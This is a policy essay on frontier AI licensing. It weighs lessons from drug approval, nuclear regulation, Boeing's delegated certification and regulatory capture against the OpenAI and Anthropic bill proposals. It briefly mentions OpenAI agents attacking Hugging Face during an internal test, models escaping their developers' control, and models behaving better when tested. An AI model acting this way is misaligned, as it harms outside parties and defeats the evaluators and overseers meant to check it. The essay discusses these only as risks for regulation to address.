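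The safety cost may be much too low because of Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and Merck withdrew in 2004. In *The Lancet* in 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44 percent of such cases are fatal. If each victim lost ten years of life, the loss was

88,000 × 0.44 × 10 ≈ 387,000 life-years

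which is more than the highest estimate of what the law saved. Faster review did not necessarily cause this loss, since the clearest evidence of the danger came from large trials that finished after approval. A slower review of the same evidence might also have said yes. But the example shows that one mistake about a popular product can outweigh years of good decisions, and a popular AI model can reach its users much faster than a painkiller can.

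Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, studied the effect of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at any other time. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in those two months (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others (six or seven). Reviewers may have taken longer over the riskier drugs, which would explain some of the difference, though the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines.

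These findings are compatible with Philipson's. Extra reviewers probably helped patients overall, while the deadlines pushed some doubtful drugs through. Carpenter and his coauthors suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines. An AI commission would have less time for each review, since Trump's voluntary scheme allows at most 30 days. It would need the power to extend a review when the evidence is incomplete, but it should have to give its reasons, or it could repeat the open-ended delays of the 1960s.

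Regulators can also save time without cutting tests. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Manufacturers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by making doses before they had the results, largely at public expense. The *Certified Safe* plan would save time in a similar way, by having the tests written while a model trains.

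### What made nuclear power expensive

Sam Altman chose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as his model when he proposed AI licensing in 2023, and critics of licensing cite the same agency as a warning. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) reports that many energy analysts blame this on the concentration of authority in the NRC and its predecessor, and on the bureaucracy and lawsuits that followed.

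*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. In the United States, costs roughly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Reactors still under construction then often cost far more. But costs rose much more slowly in France and Japan, and they fell in South Korea. All of these countries license reactors, so licensing alone does not make nuclear power prohibitively expensive. South Korea also built similar reactors one after another, which let its engineers learn from each project.

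The study used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest on loans. This leaves out much of the cost of delay. Suppose a company spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 7 percent interest. The plant costs about $6 billion if construction takes five years and about $7.2 billion if it takes ten. Critics who blame regulatory delay therefore have a stronger case than overnight costs suggest.

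*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) examines why American nuclear plants became more expensive. More than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent sites, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

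These results show that regulation was not the only cause, but they don't show exactly how much it contributed. A rule that changes halfway through construction forces engineers to redesign and supervisors to repeat inspections, and some of that expense is counted as a soft cost. Other causes were unrelated to safety rules. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates soared a few years later, so utilities cancelled many reactors they no longer needed or could not afford.

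Georgia's Vogtle plant shows that nuclear projects can run into serious trouble after regulators approve them. The NRC approved two new reactors there in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, about seven years late, and the project's cost more than doubled. Building began before the detailed design was complete, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction.

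In May 2025 President Trump ordered faster licensing and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear power by 2050. The Spectator reports that his administration accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks". One order gave the commission 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had first scheduled. Faster decisions should reduce interest costs and reassure investors, but they will not fix poor productivity on building sites, and a fixed limit could lead to last-minute approvals, as the drug deadlines did.

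### Red tape as a brake on AI

Some people who fear advanced AI see this history of delay as a reason to regulate AI the same way. In online forums they argue that if regulators reliably slow whatever they license, an FDA or NRC for AI would delay the technology even if its reviews were poor. Delaying medicines causes deaths because approved medicines mostly help people, but delay would be useful for a technology that could kill everyone. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues more broadly for deliberately slowing AI, an option it says people worried about extinction have tended to dismiss.

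The drug record supports this argument less than it first appears to. The number of new drugs fell after 1962, but spending on drug research rose severalfold over the same period, according to Grabowski and colleagues. Companies might likewise keep training ever stronger models for internal use under an AI law that made release difficult.

Whether other countries slow down also matters. After 1962, American drug companies introduced a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, selling them at home. Nuclear power kept growing in France and South Korea while American orders dried up, and China now has more reactors under construction than any other country. But the American slowdown in drugs did affect other countries. The number of American-discovered drugs reaching Britain fell sharply during the 1960s, because companies treated foreign countries as secondary markets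 and took years to change their habits. Heavy American regulation of AI could similarly delay the whole field for a while, though probably for less time if foreign developers were close behind.

Slowing a technology doesn't always make people safer. American utilities that gave up on reactors burned more coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Older reactors also stayed in service while newer designs went unbuilt. As in the earlier worked example, waiting is worse than launching immediately if no one learns anything from the delay. Supporters of deliberate overregulation can reply that safety researchers would use the time well even if the regulator did not. Researchers might, but heavy paperwork would burden them too, particularly those at small organisations that could not afford a compliance department.

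Amodei describes a mild version of this problem at Anthropic. When a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own list.

A regulator that obstructed on purpose would also be vulnerable to lawsuits and political backlash. Federal courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions, and officials could hardly tell a judge that they were aiming for delay. The nuclear industry's decades of stagnation did not last either, since resentment of the NRC helped produce the 2025 orders. Congress could avoid the legal problem by openly writing a slowdown into law, with a cap on computing power or a waiting period. This would also let voters see the tradeoff they were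 making.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Another objection is that governments should not license AI as a technology at all. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, points out in *Regulating AI* that there is no super-regulator for every product that uses electricity. An article in The Spectator describes an imaginary Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, that tried to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. Furman would have the FDA handle AI in medical devices and the FAA handle AI in aircraft. He would also make regulators count the harm from slow AI development, such as cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery and crashes that self-driving cars might have prevented.

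This approach works well where the harm depends on the use. A hospital regulator already understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do, which a general AI commission would have to learn. But the electricity comparison is incomplete, because governments also regulate the source. A state commission may have to approve a new power plant, and the NRC licenses reactors, regardless of how the electricity will be used. The danger of a reactor accident comes from the reactor, so regulating the use of electricity could not prevent one.

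Some dangers of frontier AI also come from the model itself, whatever industry uses it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when the models had no customer and no approved use. Someone who asked a model for help with a biological weapon would not be working in any industry with its own regulator. Existing agencies could therefore regulate AI in medicine, lending and transport, while a separate body covered the few developers whose models might do serious harm before anyone chose a use for them.

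### Stricter for models, faster for medicines

In the June essay in which he asked for mandatory tests of frontier models, Amodei also argues that agencies should prepare to speed up approval of medicines discovered with AI. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, he writes, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI produces many more candidates, and better ones, the present system will be overloaded.

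He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments. AI might help choose the right dose, or predict whether a drug is toxic so that fewer animal species are needed for tests. Trials could use synthetic control groups, which draw on existing data so that fewer patients go without the treatment. Agencies could also accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early measures, such as blood test results, that stand in for outcomes like longer life.

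The two positions are consistent if he is right about the risks, since safer drugs would justify lighter testing and increasingly dangerous frontier models would justify stricter testing. But better drug candidates are still a forecast, and surrogate endpoints have misled doctors before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. In a later large trial of two of these drugs, about 8 percent of the patients taking them died, compared with 3 percent of those on a placebo. Regulators could accept AI predictions for one purpose at a time, after checking them against ordinary trials.

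### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In a drug trial, researchers give one randomly chosen group the drug and another a placebo, then compare the outcomes, so officials can state the risk with a known margin of error. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor will give off after it shuts down. AI evaluators have no settled method of either kind. They also face the problem that a model may behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

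Models also become obsolete much faster than medicines. A drug may stay on sale for decades, so a ten-month review takes up little of its useful life. If developers release a new generation every six months, the same review would last longer than a model's time at the frontier. Furman notes that the FDA has already had to adapt to medical devices whose AI software keeps changing. The agency lets manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will test them. An AI commission could handle small updates that way and save full reviews for new generations.

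A check at the point of sale may also come too late, as it did for the American women who took thalidomide from test supplies. To address this, drug law now requires companies to submit a plan before they test on people. Nuclear law requires a licence before a company can load fuel into a reactor. The proposed AI gates before training and internal use would serve the same purpose.

Peltzman's case against approval depends on buyers learning from experience. In his data, the market share of the doubtful drugs from 1960–62 fell by about 13 percent a year as doctors lost interest in them. That kind of correction would not work for many AI dangers. If hackers use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the company that made the model, so it could not respond by switching to a competitor.

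Some differences make approval easier for AI. Carpenter (2024), writing about frontier models, notes that approval is more feasible when an industry has few producers. He also suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would let governments experiment and learn. But he raises the possibility that the uncertainty is too deep to handle with probabilities alone, in which case regulators would have to put at least as much effort into imagining what could go wrong as into estimating how likely it is.

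The history of drug and nuclear regulation suggests that rules and their effects can be hard to reverse. Congress removed the time limit on drug reviews in 1962 and brought back deadlines only thirty years later. American reactor builders lost experienced workers and suppliers during the long gap in orders, and these could not be replaced quickly when new licences were issued. An AI law could reduce this risk by expiring unless Congress renewed it, as the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would after seven years.

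## What older commissions and current lobbying show about capture

Critics of the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly complain that officials were too strict, while critics of other commissions complain that officials protected the companies they regulated from competitors, customers or safety rules. An AI commission would clearly be at risk of doing the same, because it would regulate a few very rich companies, and two of them have already offered Congress their own versions of the law.

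### Why a small industry tends to win

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler made the standard argument about capture in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He claimed that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

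A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products and keep prices high. Politicians want votes, campaign money and sometimes a job after leaving office. According to ProMarket (2021), a Stigler Center publication, Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year, and five companies share the $100 million equally. Each company gains $20 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer loses too little to make an afternoon at a hearing worthwhile.

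Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railway journeys were long, because trucks took less business from the railways there.

Stigler's theory was too strong. A later ProMarket article says he "overclaims", and his colleague Sam Peltzman, who also studied the 1962 drug law, offered a weaker version. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still weaken competition, because large firms handle the paperwork more easily. The 2010 Dodd-Frank law, for instance, was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

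If complying with a safety regime costs each developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 4 percent for one that takes in $500 million. The larger company can therefore gain an advantage without anyone bribing an official.

### Railways, airlines and electricity

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and small shippers complained that railways overcharged them. Five years later a railway president asked the lawyer Richard Olney whether the companies should seek to abolish it. Olney, who soon became attorney general, advised against this, writing that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, that it satisfied the public, and that commissions grew friendlier to business with age.

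For a while he was wrong. Congress strengthened the commission in 1906, and it refused several of the rate increases that railways wanted before the First World War. After 1920 it could also set minimum rates, which limited price wars. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the commission, and a trucking company that wanted a new route had to persuade the commission that the public needed the service. Existing truckers could object, and their permits became valuable enough to buy and sell.

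By the 1970s the truckers looked better protected than the railways, which were losing freight and often could not cut prices or close unprofitable lines without permission. Congress loosened regulation of both industries in 1980. Truckers' permits lost most of their value, and average rail rates fell more than 40 percent after inflation over the following decades. The railways became profitable again, which is hard to explain if the commission had simply served their interests.

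The Civil Aeronautics Board fits Stigler's theory better. From 1938 to 1978 it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. Airlines that stayed inside one state were outside its control, so economists could compare their fares with the board's. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while the board's fare from Chicago to Minneapolis, almost exactly the same distance, was about $39.

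Fares fell after deregulation, but they had also been falling before it, partly because jets were cheaper to run. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to isolate the effect of deregulation and estimated that fares were about 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. The board had not made the airlines especially rich, because airlines that couldn't compete on price competed by offering frequent flights, which flew half-empty.

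Most airlines opposed deregulation, and they lost. Senate hearings had exposed the fare gap, and the board's chairman, Alfred Kahn, wanted to open the market. So capture can be reversed, though here it took forty years. A different agency handled most aviation safety regulation, so Congress could abolish the board and leave that regulation in place. A commission that judged whether AI models were safe would not need the power to decide how many companies could build them.

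In the earliest statistical test, published in 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity rates in American states with and without utility commissions between 1907 and 1937. After allowing for differences in income, city size, fuel prices and hydropower, they found no detectable effect of regulation on rates.

That result suggests an ineffective commission more than a captured one, since a captured commission should have raised prices. It is also flawed, because cities often regulated the companies themselves in states without a commission. Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study found that the states that created commissions early had low electricity prices and profits beforehand, and that both rose afterward relative to other states. This is better evidence for Stigler's view, since it suggests that companies wanted state commissions to protect them from competition in the cities.

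### A utility that paid the chairman

In 2019 Ohio passed a law that would have collected about $150 million a year from electricity customers for two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. A household would have paid 85 cents a month. FirstEnergy and its affiliates had sent about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, who pushed the law through.

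FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer, shortly before the governor appointed him to chair the state's utility commission. Under Randazzo, the commission cancelled a requirement that FirstEnergy submit its rates for a full review in 2024. He denied wrongdoing and died before trial. FirstEnergy agreed to a $230 million penalty, legislators repealed the nuclear payments, and a federal judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison.

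Ohio had a nominating council to screen commissioners, a consumer advocate and public hearings, but these formal safeguards did not stop any of this. Federal investigators eventually exposed the scheme with the help of wiretaps. The sums in this case show that influence can cost little compared with what it buys, and FirstEnergy was much smaller than the leading AI developers.

### Boeing's inspectors

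Aviation is the model for *Certified Safe* and for Dario Amodei's June proposal. The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer keeps paying them. By late in the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

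The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of tail movement and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials, who did not learn of the change, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

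Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a fix.

Some of this was deception. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. But delegating design approval to Boeing employees made deception easier. In a 2016 survey of the employees who approved designs for the FAA, 39 percent of those who answered the question said they had felt undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbids managers to interfere with them.

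Letting manufacturers' employees approve designs had a good record before the 737 MAX, and the FAA could not easily have hired enough engineers to do the work itself. An AI agency would face the same shortage. Embedded evaluators from an outside organisation would have more freedom than Boeing's employees, who approved their own employer's designs. The evaluators would still depend on the developer to tell them what had changed, unless the agency could repeat some tests itself, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

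### How much proof capture needs

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the drug deadlines, and the historian David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which argues that people diagnose capture on thin evidence. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public, and a regulator that makes a bad decision may be underfunded or mistaken. Carpenter and Moss use the word only for cases in which the industry's intent and actions repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest. To prove capture, a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the move.

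The Ohio case easily meets this standard. The airline board meets most of it, though Congress had deliberately protected the existing airlines in 1938. The MAX case is harder to judge, because a staff shortage and Boeing's deception explain much of what happened.

Carpenter also showed that large companies can gain an advantage without capturing the regulator. A regulator that cares about its reputation will approve a familiar company's product sooner because it already knows the company's work, while a new company has to wait for officials to learn about it. An AI commission could therefore favour OpenAI over a start-up even if every commissioner was honest.

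Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulator, from weak capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm. Most evidence of industry influence shows weak capture at most. That evidence supports redesigning a commission more than abolishing it, unless the commission controls which companies can enter the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines.

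### What is known about the remedies

Industry fees can pay for staff that legislators won't fund, but they create a risk of capture when companies can take their fees to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose between federal regulators by changing their charter. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail in the crisis, supplied between 12 and 15 percent of that office's budget. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

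Something similar happened in cryptocurrency. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange later collapsed, wanted the small Commodity Futures Trading Commission to regulate digital assets rather than the better-funded and more sceptical Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*.

If five frontier developers funded an AI commission through equal fees, each would supply a fifth of its budget. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by setting the fees in law, charging them regardless of any approval, and giving developers no choice of regulator. Ball, by contrast, would have private AI regulators compete, so his plan depends heavily on the public body that can revoke their licences.

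The evidence for restricting regulators' later jobs in industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough enforcement demonstrated their skill to employers. A long ban on taking industry jobs afterwards would prevent some favours, but it would also keep out experts who expect to return to industry.

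Few AI experts work outside AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US government's AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, and *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company's hiring of former Biden officials annoyed the White House. A workable rule might allow moves between government and AI companies but require officials to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about former employers.

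Intervenors, the outside parties in a commission's hearings, address Stigler's problem of unorganised customers. Most American states fund a consumer advocate for utility cases, and Adam Fremeth and colleagues found that these offices were associated with lower allowed profits for electricity companies. California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision. An AI commission would need similar funding for intervenors, because rival developers would have reason to expose a competitor's weaknesses but little reason to argue for slowing the whole industry.

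About ten states elect their utility commissioners. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that these states had lower residential electricity prices than states with appointed commissioners. But elections also give companies another way to capture a commission. The parent company of Arizona's largest electric utility admitted in 2019 that it had spent about $10.7 million on the state's 2014 commission elections. Voters see their electricity price every month, but they would have no comparable way to notice that an AI test had become too lenient.

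### The blueprint OpenAI wrote

Early evidence on AI lobbying comes from interviews with 17 AI policy experts, reported in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by Kevin Wei and colleagues. When asked how companies influence policy, 15 experts mentioned agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. The experts worried that this influence could lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others.

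The study's seventeen opinions can show which methods insiders notice, but not how often those methods work. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study describes possible causes of capture but does not prove their effect. The texts companies write for legislators are better evidence of what the companies want.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require frontier models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that already runs voluntary tests of models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the blueprint provision by provision.

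CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and developers submitted fifteen, five models could go out untested. The shortage would be worst when several companies released models at once. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late.

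A company would also hire and pay its own yearly auditor, write its own safety framework and decide what to redact from its public reports. Khan raises a more subtle concern about measurement. CAISI would develop its tests for recursive self-improvement with the companies and rely on their figures, so companies could influence what counts as dangerous even though officials wrote the final version. This is hard to avoid while most of the expertise is inside the companies, but CAISI could publish its methods and have outsiders check them. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, so companies would not pay the auditors who judge them.

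Parts of the blueprint would burden OpenAI. Evaluations would be mandatory, their findings would be public, and the company rejected blanket protection from lawsuits. It also argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI. But replacing state frontier safety laws with a federal one, the provision that would help companies soonest, needs no new science and could take effect long before CAISI had reliable tests. Congress could remove that advantage by leaving state laws in force until the federal tests were ready.

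### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

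Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Evaluators registered with Commerce would examine each developer, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
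|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Nobody before release; lawsuits afterward | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and the courts |
| Who examines the developer | CAISI, plus an auditor the company hires | Registered evaluators the company may pay | For the largest, a licensed verifier the company hires |
| State frontier safety laws | Replaced | Partly replaced | Main parts replaced |

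Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from several specialists in AI law who thought the draft was a step backward from the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but criticised it for not requiring auditors to be licensed, since they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. In June, Anthropic's own framework had proposed rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this.

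Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the harm threshold came from California's law and the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. The draft would let a court stop internal use as well as release, and would require a report when a model escaped containment and reached outside systems. He added that Anthropic was still working on evaluator shopping and rules for pace, and would narrow the clause on state laws.

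The draft clearly reflects the company's interests, but also a reasonable fear of how the government might use its power. In February the Pentagon had barred Anthropic as a supplier, and in June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its best models. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Amodei accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology but called the concern about his models vague. Bullock conceded that weaker shutdown powers might make sense to someone who distrusted the executive branch.

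The high threshold is harder to defend, because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would not have met it. An evaluator who found a similar weakness before a catastrophe was imminent could report it, but nobody could order the developer to fix it.

The rules would do little to keep out small competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The main danger in the draft is a regulator too weak to restrain the companies it covers, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Entry barriers like the airline board's are a smaller concern.

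Companies can also exert influence by delaying a bill. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, had been close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was over whether the Commerce Department should have continuing power to seek court orders or only a right to information about risks. The report does not establish which side was right. Few utilities could hold up a federal bill by themselves, as Anthropic reportedly did.

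### Election money and the Trojan horse

The AI industry funded both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own political groups but later withdrew $25 million, according to a New York Times reporter quoted by Mowshowitz.

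Stigler's theory works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, and the AI industry did not. Companies that spend against each other may cancel out some of each other's influence. They might still agree on a weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws, since OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed some version of that trade.

President Trump is suspicious of the companies' warnings for another reason. In September he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He concluded that the danger was a hoax. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance suspected the companies' requests for regulation were "a bit of a Trojan horse".

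Industries often ask for regulation they can tolerate, though Trump is probably right that they don't ask for their own ruin. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, while its main rivals opposed it. Rules that bind every competitor can even raise profits. When Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, the companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose, because each had been advertising largely to keep up with the others.

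A shared limit on AI could work the same way. Suppose two developers each spend $30 billion a year on training and would split the market equally if both spent $20 billion instead. A rule capping both at $20 billion would save each $10 billion a year. This assumes customers would pay as much for weaker models and no company outside the rule would take their customers.

A company can sincerely fear its product and still profit from a rule against it. The cigarette ban helped the companies, but that does not make it a bad law. Vance's suspicion is a good reason to read the details of a rule, especially who enforces it and whether a company can escape it, but a poor reason to have no rule. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were spending far more money to get close to having no rule.

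### A commission the president can dismiss

Political leaders, as well as industry, can take over a regulator. Congress used to protect many federal commissioners from political pressure by letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

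On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal by the president, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises such power. The ruling overturned what remained of a 1935 decision that had supported independent commissions for 90 years.

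The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI commission that licensed developers and punished violations. The dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that in October the justices let stand a ruling that allowed Trump to fire a member of the National Labor Relations Board.

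The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The court treats it as a special institution in the tradition of the early national banks, and on the same day refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, without giving her a chance to respond. Bomboy (2026) describes that ruling as narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new AI regulator could hardly claim the same history, even if it issued charters to companies as Representative Jayapal proposes.

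ControlAI's plan relies on staggered terms and a limit on how many commissioners can come from one party. Congress can still set terms, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can dismiss commissioners before their terms end. It is unclear whether rules on party balance are still enforceable, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026). Before the ruling, Trump had already ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review, and he can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses.

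The change could weaken or strengthen an AI regulator, depending on the president. A president who wanted faster AI could tell commissioners to approve a doubtful model, and one with a grudge could tell them to block a safe one. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in stock purchases in technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, The New Republic reported, so the next dispute over a model might involve a company he partly owns. Anthropic has filed two lawsuits claiming that the government's restrictions on it were retaliation, and courts have disagreed about whether to suspend the restrictions, according to MeriTalk.

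The FRONTIER Act would give its AI office little independence to begin with. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge of frontier AI without a Senate vote. Requiring Senate confirmation would be an easy improvement, and Slaughter does not prevent it.

Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency* reports that eleven former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had warned that removal at will could turn their agency into "a politically partisan body". Congress can still require several commissioners, open hearings, written reasons and evidence, and courts can overturn a decision that lacks them. A public record would at least make an unexplained change of direction easier to see and challenge.

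Anthropic's court route looks better after Slaughter, because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge. A judge could refuse a politically motivated request to shut down a company. But the judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked, so the route gives no protection against a president who ignores a dangerous model.

State regulators could act in that case, because the ruling does not apply to officials who answer to governors and voters. Mowshowitz reported that eight states suing OpenAI asked a court in October to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. A federal law that took this power from the states would leave the decision to stop a model largely to officials the president can fire.

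## How much lead a country has to spend on a slowdown

An American commission would have no authority over developers in China. If it held back OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while Chinese companies kept going, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. Dario Amodei accepts much of this objection, writing in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. The size of the lead therefore limits what a national regulator could do alone. Estimates of the lead from 2026 range from about two months to ten.

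### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index, then works out how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

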